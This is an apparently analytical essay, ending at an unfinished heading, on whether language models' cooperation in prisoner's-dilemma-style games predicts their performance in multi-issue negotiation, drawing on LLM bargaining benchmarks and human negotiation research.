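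In December 2026 Yale University publicised an analysis of 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading AI models. *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026), Newsroom America's report of the notice, names neither the models nor a paper. The source is almost certainly Bergemann and colleagues' tournament from April 2026, because it has the same number of negotiations and models, and four of its five authors work at Yale.

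In that tournament, every model bargained against every other as both buyer and seller. One model opened with an extreme price, then conceded enough to close, and had the highest share of the surplus and the highest deal rate. A cautious model that conceded quickly had the lowest share and the lowest deal rate when it was buying.

A cooperative agent might concede quickly, so this is some evidence against expecting cooperative agents to do well even on agreement rate. But the paper covers only five models and compares bargaining styles, not cooperation scores. Its negotiations also concern a single price. If a buyer would pay up to 100 and a seller would accept as little as 60, any price between the two gives a joint surplus of 40, and the price only determines how they split it. An accommodating agent might do better at finding trades across issues, but these negotiations have only one issue.

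Satisfaction ratings reflect points even less closely. In December 2025 Anthropic ran a one-week market in which Claude agents bought and sold goods for 69 of its employees. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, sellers whose agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5 got $2.68 more on average for the same item than sellers whose agents ran on the smaller Haiku 4.5, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. These differences were large relative to the median price of $12, but the people with weaker agents didn't notice that they were losing out. Those ratings came from the agents' own clients, and a negotiating partner's rating could be just as poor a measure of what the partner gained.

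Satisfaction is still worth recording when the parties will meet again. GlobeNewswire's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an MIT competition that compared agents on deals reached, value claimed, value created and the counterpart's subjective value. *PieArena* found that models that reach similar deals can differ in how often they deceive, how accurately they calculate and what reputation they earn.

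### Scoreable games and what they measure

Much of the research on language models and multi-issue negotiation derives from a classroom exercise. *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2024) adapted a role-play, used by negotiation teachers since the 1980s, about building a sports complex. Six parties, including the company behind the project, an environmental league and a labour union, negotiate over five issues with three to five options each, which makes 720 possible deals.

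Each party has a secret table that scores deals out of 100 points and a threshold below which it should refuse. The company opens with its ideal deal. Over 24 turns, the parties comment on earlier proposals or make new ones, and the company then proposes a final deal. The deal passes if at least five parties reach their thresholds, including the company and the project's funder, who each hold a veto. Otherwise each party gets its no-deal value, which is usually equal to its threshold. About 7 per cent of possible deals can pass.

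The main score is the share of games in which the final deal passes. A stricter version requires all six parties to reach their thresholds. The researchers also recorded how often an agent proposed a deal below its own threshold, and how often it revealed its secret scores. GPT-4, the best model at the time, reached a passing deal in 81 per cent of its games and met all six thresholds in 33 per cent. Those figures came from the best of six prompts. With a prompt that asked for every reasoning step the researchers had devised, the same model reached a passing deal in 15 per cent of games.

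Two later teams re-ran the test and found that it measured less negotiation than it seemed to. In *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, García, Hájková and colleagues (2025) had the company's agent write the final deal without hearing from the others. Over ten games, GPT-4o mini produced an acceptable deal 80 per cent of the time after a full negotiation and 90 per cent of the time after thinking once, alone. Qwen 2.5 32B produced one 60 per cent of the time after negotiating, and the single deal it wrote alone was also acceptable.

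The agents did not need to talk because the public description made their secret preferences easy to guess. Any reader can guess that the environmental league wants the option labelled environmental improvement and that the neighbouring cities want compensation. The other five agents also did not vote. The code accepted a deal for a party whenever that party's points reached its threshold, so those agents could influence the result only by persuading the company.

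García and colleagues add that the game leaves little room to improve a deal once the parties have found an acceptable one. In the base game, 62 of the 77 acceptable deals they counted were Pareto-efficient, meaning that no party could do better without another doing worse. This objection is weaker for Game 3, one of the variants, where only 34 of 89 acceptable deals were Pareto-efficient.

Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, asked whether the test ranks models consistently. They ran three models on the base game and its variants, 20 times each, and compared the results with the original ones for GPT-4. They also wrote a simple program in which the parties take turns changing the current proposal. Each party improves the proposal for itself, one issue at a time in random order, until the proposal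 meets that party's threshold. The table gives the percentage of games that passed.

| | Base game | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 81 | 65 | 70 | 86 |
| GPT-4o mini | 55 | 35 | 15 | 55 |
| Mistral-Small | 80 | 25 | 40 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85 | 80 | 30 | 80 |
| Simple program | 63 | 79 | 68 | 83 |

Mistral-Small passed one time fewer than Qwen in the base game and two times more in Game 2. In Game 3 it never passed, while Qwen passed 16 of 20 times. The models rank differently again on the stricter score. In the base game, Qwen passed slightly more often than GPT-4 but never satisfied all six parties. The program, which cannot converse, beat GPT-4o mini in every game.

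Giving agents a greedy disposition through their prompts had no consistent effect on agreement, and the effect differed between models. When every party was greedy, Qwen's pass rate in the base game fell from 85 to 15 per cent, while GPT-4o mini's fell only from 55 to 50 per cent. When two parties were greedy, GPT-4o mini's pass rate rose to 95 per cent.

Carrasco Pollo and colleagues also found errors in the original code. If the company's last proposal was unreadable, the code scored an earlier one. If a model left out a formatting tag, the code showed that model's private reasoning to the other parties, and this second error caused most of the apparent leaks of secret scores in the researchers' runs. Newer models also score close to the maximum on the base game, with one small DeepSeek model passing 95 per cent. A correlation between cooperation scores and this benchmark would therefore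 mostly reflect how well one agent guesses a compromise from a written description.

### The choice of opponent

In both reproductions, each model played all six parties. Self-play is easy to run, but it can't measure how well an agent protects its own interests. When one model plays both sides of a two-party negotiation, its own average surplus is exactly half the joint surplus, however it negotiates. An agent can score very well against a copy of itself even if a tougher opponent would easily exploit it. Abdelnabi and colleagues tried some mixed groups, in which GPT-4 agents earned more than GPT-3.5 agents in the same role.

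Cross-play reveals these differences, but the ranking depends on who else is playing. Suppose two traders gain a surplus of 30 each when they negotiate with each other. A hard bargainer gains 42 against a trader and leaves the trader 2, and two hard bargainers never agree, so both gain nothing. If half the opponents are traders and the rest are hard bargainers, a hard bargainer averages 21 and a trader 16. If only one opponent in ten is a trader, the hard bargainer averages 4.2 and the trader 4.8.

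Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues, in *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, deal with this by treating the choice of model as a move in a larger game, called a meta-game. They run negotiations to estimate how well each model does against the others, then look for an equilibrium, a mix of models in which nobody would gain by switching to another. If p is the share of traders in the example above, a trader averages 30p + 2(1 − p) and a hard bargainer averages 42p. The two are equal when p is one seventh. Everyone then averages 6, a fifth of the 30 they would average if they all used traders.

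The equilibrium gives a fixed basis for comparing agents. A model's regret is how much a party loses at the equilibrium by using that model instead of the best one. In this example, a model that always settled for a surplus of 2 would have a regret of 4. Welfare is the parties' total gain. A division is envy-free if neither party would rather have the other's share. In the workshop, the trade across issues is envy-free, but A's hard bargain is not, because B values its own share at 42 and A's at 58.

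Smithline and colleagues compared nine versions of language models with simpler programs at dividing items that each side valued differently. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o, both since superseded, best balanced welfare and fairness and were the hardest to exploit. Gemini and Claude models showed systematic weaknesses against a rigid program called Tough.

Newer models' rankings also depend on the opponent. The suppliers in *E-Commerce Bench* follow six patterns of behaviour. On average, the supplier's pattern affected the result much less than the choice of model did, but a model's rank could shift by as many as thirteen places against a particular kind of supplier.

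### Where agents lose value

Cosentino and colleagues tested whether agents negotiating a car sale can make use of knowing what the other side wants. They gave one side, both sides or neither a ranked list of the other's priorities, and ran 100 negotiations in each condition with Qwen3-235B. When only the seller had the list, its average normalised utility fell from 0.446 to 0.402 and the buyer's rose from 0.650 to 0.719, even though an informed seller should be able to offer what the buyer cares about most and charge for it.

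More negotiations also broke down, 22 per cent compared with 13 per cent. The experimenters had set each party's reservation value at the value of the worst contract it could sign, so almost any contract was better for both parties than no deal. The averages may leave out the breakdowns, as the paper's figures for a second experiment do. If so, counting each breakdown as zero cancels the buyer's gain too.

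In their written reasoning, the models identified the other side's main priorities early and mostly correctly. But when they made a concession, they seldom gained anything on their own priorities in the same offer. Sellers who gave up their preferred car model or interior got practically the same price as sellers who didn't. The final price depended far more on the first price anyone mentioned than on how important price was to either party.

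Cosentino and colleagues then required both agents to name something to give and something to ask for in return before every offer. With both sides informed, this requirement raised the breakdown rate from 13 to 20 per cent and brought the deals no closer to the Pareto frontier. Without the requirement, information had cut the average distance to the frontier from 0.084 to 0.053. The agents therefore used the information to reach more efficient deals but not to bargain for themselves, and a test that reported only joint surplus would not show this failure.

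In negotiations with vetoes, a good deal may never come to a vote. Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, had Qwen3-Next-80B play three representatives, each told to get the most for its own group. One asked for a plan, another made the only offer, and all three had to approve it. In one game, the groups would get 41, 42 and 42 points without a deal. The second representative asked for a plan worth 51, 58 and 60. The proposer instead offered one worth 77, 33 and 71, and the second representative vetoed it.

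A record of the vote would make the second representative look like the obstacle, even though it had asked for a deal that was better than the fallback for everyone. In all 60 games of the final experiment, the party at risk of a loss also asked for a plan that helped all three groups, but only 6 games ended with such a plan. When Ali showed the proposer how many groups would gain from each plan, 31 games did. The proposer could already have worked this out from the payoffs it had. Voters approved every offer that helped all three groups, and the party that stood to lose vetoed every other offer.

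The count left plenty of room for improvement, since two of the four plans helped everyone and a proposer choosing at random would have offered one of them half the time. Ali's games are also simpler than most negotiations, with public payoffs, a fixed menu and a single offer. Agreement rate alone would make majority rule look far better than unanimity. In an earlier set of games with GPT-4.1, majority rule passed 15 of 24 offers and unanimity passed only 2, but all 15 came at some group's expense, while the 2 benefited everyone.

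In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees each brought a book to give away and talked briefly with Claude about their tastes. Claude agents then swapped the books on their behalf. Anthropic found that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mainly because the agents had too little information about the people they represented. Given two books, an agent could identify the one its person preferred 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Tests with point tables leave out this difficulty because every agent starts with an exact statement of what its side wants.

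## Why a willingness to cooperate does not by itself find a good deal

Economists often describe how considerate an agent is with a single number, w. The agent's utility is its own points plus w times its partner's points, where w is 0 for a selfish agent and 1 for an agent that values both parties' points equally. The same w predicts the agent's behavior in both a prisoner's dilemma and a negotiation, so it helps show when behavior in one should predict behavior in the other.

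### The weight a cooperator needs

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, if the partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 + 3w to the agent and defecting is worth 5, because the partner then gets nothing. Cooperating is at least as good when w is 2/3 or more. If the partner defects, cooperating is worth 5w and defecting is worth 1 + w, so cooperating is at least as good when w is 1/4 or more.

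The threshold is lower against a defector because the agent gives up less by cooperating and its partner gains more. Cooperating with a defector loses the agent 1 point and gives the partner 4 more, while cooperating with a cooperator loses the agent 2 and gives the partner 3 more. An agent with a w of one half would therefore cooperate with defectors and defect against cooperators. If the agent thinks its partner will cooperate with probability q, it needs a w of at least (1 + q) ÷ (4 − q) to cooperate, which rises with q.

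People tend to do the reverse. Pletzer et al. (2018) discuss the goal-expectation hypothesis, which holds that people cooperate when they both want a good joint outcome and expect their partner to cooperate. A single weight leaves out this reciprocity, so it is only a rough model of a human cooperator.

Even within the model, a cooperation score is a poor measure of w. Agents with a w of 0.7 and a w of 3 both cooperate every time and get the same perfect score, but they would negotiate very differently.

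### The same weight in a negotiation

In the workshop example, a day of machine time is worth 7 points to firm A and 3 to firm B, and a day of engineers' time is worth 3 to A and 7 to B. Suppose A knows these values, can choose the division, and counts each of B's points as w of its own. Keeping a day of engineers' time is worth 3 to A and giving it to B is worth 7w, so A gives it up once w passes 3/7, or about 0.43. Keeping a day of machine time is worth 7 and giving it up is worth 3w, so A keeps the machines until w passes 7/3.

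For any w between 3/7 and 7/3, A's favourite division is the trade that gives each firm 70 points. With a lower w, A would keep everything, and with a higher one, such as 3, it would give everything away and end up with less than the 40 points it could get without a deal. Except for agents with a w above 7/3, every agent that always cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma would also choose the trade. When the parties know each other's priorities, the game score should therefore predict reasonably well which agents want that deal.

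Selfish agents can reach a good deal too. B has to agree, so A can't keep everything. Starting from an even split, each day of engineers' time that A swaps for a day of machine time gains both firms 7 − 3 = 4 points. Five such swaps take both firms from 50 points to 70, and neither needs to care about the other to want each swap. The contract ensures that both deliver, much as contracts got selfish models to cooperate in *CoopEval*.

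If A were selfish, it would still prefer its hard bargain, which gives A 82 points and B 42. But that deal also gives A all the machine time. The main gain in this example comes from B giving up the machines, and A wants them whether or not it cares about B. A's concern for B affects how many of the engineers' days A tries to keep.

This changes if A is wrong about what B wants. De Dreu (2014), a review of negotiation research, describes a common mistake called the fixed-pie perception. Negotiators who lack information about the other side assume that it wants the same things as they do, and to the same degree. If A makes this mistake, it believes that a day of machine time is worth 7 points to either firm and a day of engineers' time is worth 3, so every possible division seems to add up to 100 points. A then wants as many of those points as possible for itself if w is below 1, or for B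 if w is above 1. If w is exactly 1, A doesn't mind who gets them.

No value of w makes A prefer the trade. A would also expect B to turn it down, since ten days of engineers' time seem worth only 30 points to B, who can get 40 without a deal. A fair-minded A would have another reason to avoid the trade, which looks like a 70–30 split in A's favour. The even split looks fairer, but it gives each firm 20 points less than the trade would.

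Generosity can make the mistake worse. Suppose each firm must hand over one of the two resources, has a w above 1, and assumes that the other shares its priorities. A gives up the machines because it thinks B wants them most, and B gives up the engineers for the same reason. Each gets 30 points, when each could have had 70.

A negotiator is usually uncertain about the other side's priorities. Let r be the probability A assigns to B having the opposite priorities to its own, and 1 − r the probability that B has the same ones. A then expects a day of engineers' time to be worth 3 + 4r to B, and a day of machine time 7 − 4r. If A again chooses the division, it picks the trade when w lies between 3 ÷ (3 + 4r) and 7 ÷ (7 − 4r).

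| A's belief that B has the opposite priorities (r) | A picks the trade when w is between |
|---|---|
| 0 | never |
| 0.25 | 0.75 and 1.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 and 1.40 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 and 1.75 |
| 1 | 0.43 and 2.33 |

An agent with a w of 0.7 always cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma, where everyone can see the payoffs. In the workshop, it picks the trade only if r is above about 0.32. Concern for the partner gives an agent a reason to want a deal that is good for both sides and to stop short of taking everything it can, but the agent can identify such a deal only if it has information about the partner's priorities.

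A considerate agent may still be better at getting this information. Telling a partner what matters most is risky, because the partner can use it to demand more in return, but an agent that cares about the joint result may be more willing to take that risk. If cooperation scores do predict how well agents negotiate, this is one of the more plausible reasons.

### Motive and information in human negotiators

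Selfish people can also learn each other's priorities. *Social Motives in Negotiation* sorted people by social value orientation, a measure of how much weight they give to other people's outcomes. It then compared pairs of prosocial people, pairs of selfish ("proself") people and mixed pairs in a simulated job negotiation. Within each type, the pairs that did well together shared more information about their priorities and argued less. The other strategies these successful pairs used differed by type.

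Another experiment varied motive and information separately, so it is a close human counterpart to the workshop example. The experimenters encouraged some pairs to be egoistic and others to be prosocial. They also had half the pairs in each group consider the negotiation from the other side's point of view. The table gives the average joint outcome, in points, for each of the four conditions, which had 22 pairs each.

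| | Own point of view | Partner's point of view |
|---|---|---|
| Egoistic pairs | 251 | 296 |
| Prosocial pairs | 297 | 303 |

Egoistic pairs who considered only their own side did much worse than prosocial pairs. When both kinds of pair considered the partner's side, the difference was not statistically significant. People who considered the partner's side estimated the partner's interests more accurately and traded more across issues as the negotiation went on.

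Prosocial people reached good outcomes partly by conceding more, especially at the start, which left fewer issues unresolved. Pairs could settle some issues and fail on others, and unresolved issues account for most of the gap in the table. On the issues that pairs did settle, all four groups averaged between 26.1 and 26.6 points. A prosocial motive therefore helped these people agree, but there is little sign that it helped them find better terms.

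### Why firmness helps

If concern for the partner leads people to concede, it could also lead them to settle too soon. Dual concern theory, which Dean Pruitt and Jeffrey Rubin set out in 1986, treats concern for oneself and concern for the other side as separate. A negotiator who cares only about their own outcome tries to force the other side to give in, while one who cares only about the other side's outcome yields. A negotiator who cares about both isn't satisfied with either approach, so they look for a deal that serves both sides.

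An older theory by Morton Deutsch emphasises whether negotiators have cooperative or competitive goals. De Dreu, Weingart and Kwon (2000), in *Influence of social motives on integrative negotiation*, tested it against dual concern theory with a meta-analysis of 28 studies. They compared prosocial with egoistic negotiators and sorted the studies by resistance to yielding, meaning how reluctant the negotiators were to give ground. Prosocial negotiators argued less, did more problem solving and reached higher joint outcomes when resistance to yielding was high or unknown, but not when it was low. This result favours dual concern theory.

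According to De Dreu, people in these studies were firmer when they had set ambitious goals, had a good alternative to the deal or had to answer to the group they represented. They cared more about the other side when they expected to meet it again, felt empathy for it or saw it as part of their own group.

The workshop example shows why firmness can help. If the firms divide the time in whole days, there are 121 possible divisions, and 38 of them give both firms at least the 40 points they could get elsewhere. Some of these deals are poor, with a joint surplus as low as 4. If each firm refuses anything below 60 points, only five divisions remain, each with a joint surplus of at least 44. Two considerate firms that would settle for less can stop at the even split, where the joint surplus is 20, but firms that hold out for 60 have to keep looking until they come close to the trade.

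Demanding too much can prevent a deal. No division gives both firms more than 70 points, so if each insists on 75, they will never agree.

The meta-analysis leaves some doubt because its results varied with whether a study had been published, how the researchers recruited people and how they treated pairs who failed to agree. The "unknown" group adds to the doubt, because a study that didn't measure firmness can't show that firmness made the difference.

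Direct tests of the theory have also had mixed results. *A Test of the Motivations Underlying Choice of Conflict Strategies* (1999) examined what people were thinking when they chose how to handle a conflict. As the theory predicts, concern for oneself was associated with dominating and concern for the other with obliging, and the analyses explained up to 41 per cent of the variation. But the combinations of the two concerns did not have their predicted effects on other strategies. The meta-analysis bears more directly on the deals people reach, since this study tested how they choose a strategy.

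### People who give too much

Dual concern theory predicts that people who care a lot about each other may negotiate badly. *Negotiation Process and Outcome of Stranger Dyads and Dating Couples* (Fry, Firestone and Williams, 1983) compared dating couples with mixed-sex pairs of strangers in a negotiation where they could trade across issues. The couples tended to reach lower joint outcomes.

Perhaps neither partner wanted to push, so they settled before finding the best trade. But the experimenters could not randomly assign people to be couples or strangers, and the two groups may differ in other ways. Couples may also have cared less about the whole exercise, which might explain the result. Not caring which partner got more points would not by itself explain it, since a couple that shares its winnings should still want the largest total.

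Amanatullah, Morris and Curhan (2008), in *Negotiators who give too much*, studied unmitigated communion, a concern for others so strong that it crowds out concern for oneself. People high in this trait worried that asking for more would damage the relationship, and they got worse terms as a result. Even when both sides could have gained, pairs who were both high in the trait created less joint value, although they were pleased with the relationship.

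An evaluator who asked these pairs how satisfied they were would have rated them highly. They would probably also do well in a prisoner's dilemma, because that game, unlike the negotiation, does not distinguish someone who gives up points to avoid upsetting a partner from someone who is pursuing the larger total.

### Personality, ability and bargaining

In their 2013 meta-analysis, *On the role of personality, cognitive ability, and emotional intelligence*, Sharma, Bottom and Elfenbein found that cognitive ability, emotional intelligence and many personality traits all help to predict how well people negotiate. Researchers had long believed that individual differences matter little in negotiation, a view that Sharma, Bottom and Elfenbein trace to an early review based on few data.

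This is encouraging for predicting negotiation from a test, but it doesn't single out cooperativeness. If cognitive ability also predicts results, a cooperation score has to improve on the prediction from ability alone. Some traits that make people pleasant to deal with could also lose them points. De Dreu notes that agreeable people are more inclined to concede and that prosocial people concede more.

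Personality is also only weakly correlated with behaviour in the games. Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet (2020) pooled studies of people playing six economic games, including the prisoner's dilemma, and found average correlations between traits and prosocial choices ranging from −0.18 to 0.26. If a trait correlated at 0.26 with both game choices and negotiation results, and nothing else connected the choices to the results, then choices and results would correlate at only about 0.07 (0.26 × 0.26).

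That calculation may be too pessimistic, because questionnaires measure traits imperfectly and the games may reflect a tendency that questionnaires miss. The best evidence for this comes from people who have played several games.

### A stable tendency to cooperate

*Humans display a 'cooperative phenotype' that is domain general and temporally stable* (Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand, 2014) draws on thousands of decisions by more than 1,400 people. People who cooperated in one game tended to cooperate in others. They also tended to cooperate again about four months later, and the correlations over time were as strong as those between games. Their choices in the games correlated with their reports of their own behaviour and with their behaviour in a task where they could put in real effort to help. A similar pattern has since appeared among more than 7,000 people in Norway, Sweden, Austria and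 the United States.

This is substantial evidence that the games measure something real and lasting in people. But Peysakhovich and colleagues also found that people's willingness to help others at their own expense was not correlated with willingness to punish those who break a norm, or with a lack of competitiveness. A person can therefore be both cooperative in this sense and competitive, and a negotiator may need to be both.

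In *Does Cooperation in the Laboratory Reflect the Operation of a Broad Trait?*, McAuliffe, Forster and colleagues (2018) had people play a trust game and a dictator game, in which one player alone decides how much money to share. The tendency common to both games was moderately related to how altruistic and trustworthy people seemed to themselves and to those who knew them. But when many of the same people played again later, the relationship was no longer significant. Their experience with the games may have changed what the games measured.

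### From the games to behaviour outside them

A tendency that is stable across games still might not predict what people do elsewhere. Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez (2019) ran one of the most thorough tests of this in *On the external validity of social preference games*. According to their 2015 working paper, 363 volunteers came to the laboratory at the London School of Economics on three days in one week. On the second day they played seven one-shot games, including dictator, trust and public goods games. On the third they did an unrelated task and collected £30 in notes and coins, so that everyone had change.

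Outside the door, a research assistant asked each person for help. Depending on the day, the request was to carry two boxes downstairs, lend a phone, or give money to a children's charity, an environmental charity or the laboratory itself. According to the working paper, 88 per cent of people carried the boxes, 70 per cent lent their phone and between 33 and 58 per cent gave money.

The games correlated well with each other but hardly at all with these requests. Of the 48 correlations between game decisions, 32 were statistically significant. LSE's *Carrying firewood*, a summary of the research, reports that only one of the 40 correlations between games and requests was significant in the published version, when chance alone would produce about two. None was significant after a correction for the number of tests. Campbell and Fiske warned about this pattern, in which measures agree partly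 because they share a method.

The experiment could easily have missed a weak relationship, though. Each person faced only one request, so there were only about 50 people per request. With so few people, a true correlation of 0.14 would be statistically significant only about one time in six. And because nearly everyone carried the boxes, there was little variation for the games to predict.

Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez pooled earlier research on games and field behaviour and found an average correlation of 0.14. *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field* (Wang and Navarro-Martinez, 2023) reports that 39.7 per cent of the correlations in that research were significant. A correlation of 0.14 means that the games accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in what people did. Even this may be too high, since researchers are more likely to publish positive results.

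Wang and Navarro-Martinez then tried to improve the prediction by making the game more like the behaviour it was meant to predict. Each student played one or two of four versions of the dictator game, and a few days later a woman collecting for charity approached them on campus. The standard game, with another student as the recipient, correlated at 0.21 with what they gave her. Replacing the student with a charity made no real difference. The correlation rose to about 0.58 when students also had to earn the money before deciding, and to 0.65 when they had to hand it to a collector in person.

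The more realistic versions did no better at predicting whether the same students would look into volunteering. The gain came from matching one particular situation, so the 0.65 does not show that the game had become a better measure of generosity in general. One group of students played both the standard game and the version with a charity as recipient, and each of the two versions with earned money had its own group. Donations on campus were similar in all three groups.

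Navarro-Martínez and Wang defend the games in another way, by pointing to measurement error. A single choice is a noisy sign of what someone is like, and so is a single good deed. In the standard formula,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the game × reliability of the behaviour)

Suppose the true correlation is 0.6, but a single game choice has a reliability of 0.3 and a single day's behaviour has a reliability of 0.2. The observed correlation would be only 0.15, about what the earlier research found. Averaging over seven games and 14 days would raise the reliabilities to about 0.75 and 0.78, and the observed correlation to about 0.46.

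Those numbers are invented, but Navarro-Martínez and Wang found the same kind of improvement. They had people play three games on seven occasions and tracked their helpful acts for 14 days. The more games and acts they combined, the better the games predicted how helpful people were. Haesevoets, Van Hiel and colleagues (2020), in *Do multiple-trial games better reflect prosocial behavior than single-trial games?*, also combined many choices, including some in prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs, and compared them with people's reports of their donations, commuting and environmental habits. They argue that earlier results were weak partly because studies combined too few measurements.

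So a game can predict human behaviour fairly well if it closely resembles the behaviour, or if researchers average over many observations of both. But donating, lending a phone and carrying boxes all involve giving something up for someone else, as does cooperating in a one-shot dilemma. Negotiation also requires people to discover what the other side wants and to hold out for a better deal, so it resembles the games less than these acts do.

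### Why AI agents may differ from people

De Dreu, Weingart and Kwon's meta-analysis of 28 studies found that prosocial motives had similar effects whether they came from a lasting trait or from instructions or incentives. That gives researchers some reason to expect useful results from giving an AI model a motive in its prompt.

The evidence that people have a stable tendency to cooperate is harder to apply to AI models. People who cooperated in one game still tended to cooperate months later, but adding one sentence about maximising points made several models switch from cooperating to defecting. A model may have no single w to measure, because its effective weight may depend on the prompt, and a negotiation prompt will differ from a game prompt.

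Averaging over repeated plays may also help less with models than with people, whose errors differ from one occasion to the next. Most of the models that Pal and colleagues tested made the same opening move in all 50 trials, so 50 trials gave little more information than one. To get the benefit that averaging has with people, an experimenter would have to vary the wording, the payoffs and the story. Models' training data also includes a great deal of writing about these games, and McAuliffe and colleagues' results suggest that even a little experience can change what a game measures in people.

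Models may also miss good trades for different reasons than people do. People often miss a trade because they assume that the other side shares their priorities. When Cosentino and colleagues had models negotiate over a car, the models mostly identified the other side's priorities correctly but got little in return for their concessions. The workshop example assumes that once A knows B's priorities, it can turn that knowledge into a good offer, but with a language model that ability needs testing too.

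Firmness is perhaps the most uncertain part of the comparison between people and AI agents. A person may hold out because of pride, a good alternative or a boss to answer to. An AI agent may have a reservation value in its prompt and nothing that makes it seek a better deal than that. If its training has also made it accommodating, it could score high on cooperation and get poor deals, like the negotiators who give too much. It could equally bargain hard when told to represent a client, however it plays a prisoner's dilemma. The human studies can't show which is more likely, because they compare people with one another, and the differences between models come from training methods and instructions with no close human equivalent.

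## Tests of the same AI agents in simple games and in bargaining

A direct test would be to give many models both a one-shot social dilemma and a multi-issue negotiation, then correlate the results. Nobody seems to have published such a study. Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens relate game scores to teamwork rather than to bargaining. The closest evidence comes from a survey of 25 models across dozens of games and a contest between agents that all ran on one model. Both included some bargaining, but neither reports the correlation.

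### Cooperation and bargaining demands in 25 models

Affonso collected 826,990 decisions from models by seven developers in 38 games. Ten measure cooperation: four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three public goods games, and one game each about over-harvesting, sharing a restaurant bill and crowding into a bar. Three others involve bargaining. In the Nash demand game, two players simultaneously name a share of 100 tokens, and both get nothing if the shares add up to more than 100. In the alternating-offers game, they take turns proposing a split while the pot shrinks. The third game has three issues that the players value differently, so they should be able to trade concessions across issues.

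Cooperation scores ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. In cross-play, the models demanded between 32 and 51 per cent of the total, whatever their cooperation score. Affonso says this suggests that cooperativeness and aggressiveness in negotiation are independent. If so, a cooperation score can't predict how aggressively a model will negotiate.

The range of demands leaves out the most cooperative models, which matter most to this argument. Affonso ran two experiments. In one, 16 mostly cheap models played each other, copies of themselves and simple programs, with five trials per pairing in each game. In the other, nine stronger models played only the programs, with one trial each. The four models that cooperated about 70 per cent of the time were all in the stronger group, so they have no results against other models. Among the models that do have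 such results, Gemini 3 Flash cooperated most, at 56.8 per cent.

A narrow range of demands is also compatible with any correlation between demands and cooperation. Suppose GPT-5 Nano demanded 0.51, Gemini 3 Flash demanded 0.32, and the other 14 models fell on a straight line between them when demands were plotted against cooperation. The demands would span the range Affonso reports, and their correlation with cooperation would be −1.

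The same data weakly suggest that models that cooperate more demand less in bargaining. Claude models demanded 32 to 41 per cent in Nash demand games, while OpenAI's newest models demanded more. Claude models cooperated 60 per cent of the time and OpenAI's models 30 per cent, on a simple average of the scores in the supplement. (The supplement's own averages by developer are slightly lower, without explanation.) Two developers are far too few to establish a trend.

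Bargaining results for each model would show whether cooperation scores predict how the models bargain. Affonso's supplement has tables of cooperation, final-round behaviour, reciprocity and vocabulary, but none of the models' bargaining demands. Affonso has published the raw data, so anyone could now calculate the correlation between cooperation and demands.

Even then, the correlation would be with demands, which are a poor measure of negotiation performance. Two models that each demand 41 tokens in the Nash demand game get 41 each and leave 18 unclaimed. Average demands between 0.32 and 0.51 of the total would rarely add up to more than the total, so a model near the bottom of that range is mostly asking for less than it could have had.

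In the three-issue game, the share a player demands doesn't show whether the players found a good trade. In the workshop example, a firm with half of the joint points could have 50 points from the even split or 70 from the trade. Affonso recorded how large and how variable the demands were, but not surplus or efficiency, and notes that negotiation in natural language is still untested.

Bargaining over one issue may also hide differences between models that would appear in bargaining over several. *PieArena* rated models' reputations in both settings. The average ratings ran from 0.559 to 0.591 with one issue and from 0.567 to 0.673 with several, a range about three times as wide.

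### What the repeated games add to the score

The cooperation scores don't come from one-shot games either, so they depend partly on how each model's partners behaved.

Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in every first round. After that, it cooperated 92.8 per cent of the time when its partner had cooperated in the previous round and 4.5 per cent of the time when its partner had defected. Its partners were all simple programs, and they had cooperated in the previous round about 72 per cent of the time. These figures give an expected cooperation rate of about 68 per cent after the first round (0.72 × 92.8 + 0.28 × 4.5) and about 71 per cent over all rounds. If its partners had cooperated only half the time, the same behaviour would have produced a rate of about 54 per cent over all rounds.

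Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored 39.8 per cent, met partners who cooperated half the time, so some of the gap between the two models may come from their partners. The difference in how often partners cooperated can't all be luck, because programs such as tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move, cooperate more with a cooperative model. GPT-5.3 played against the same kinds of program as Opus, but they cooperated with it only 53 per cent of the time. Still, the nine stronger models, which average 55 per cent, met different opponents from the other 16, which average 30 per cent, so comparing the two groups mixes the effect of a stronger model with the effect of different opponents.

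The prompt gave the number of rounds, usually ten, so the last round is the closest these games come to a one-shot choice. The table gives cooperation rates for six of the models, as percentages.

| | All rounds | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5 | 100 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0 | 100 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2 | 86.9 | 54.1 | 0.0 |
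| GPT-4.1 | 53.7 | 89.7 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.7 | 62.5 | 30.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4.1 cooperated more than half the time overall, but in the last round their cooperation rates were almost the same as GPT-5 Nano's. Using the overall score in place of a one-shot score would rank these models quite differently.

Affonso suggests that Claude models keep cooperating at the end of the game because they value cooperation for its own sake, but concedes that they may not reason backwards from the last round. They may also be copying their partner's previous move, as they did earlier.

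In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players earn more by taking turns defecting than by always cooperating. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points per round. A lone defector gets 7 and the partner gets 0, so players who take turns average 3.5 each. Two models that did this would be doing something close to a negotiated trade, but their cooperation score would fall to 50 per cent.

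### Drift between model generations

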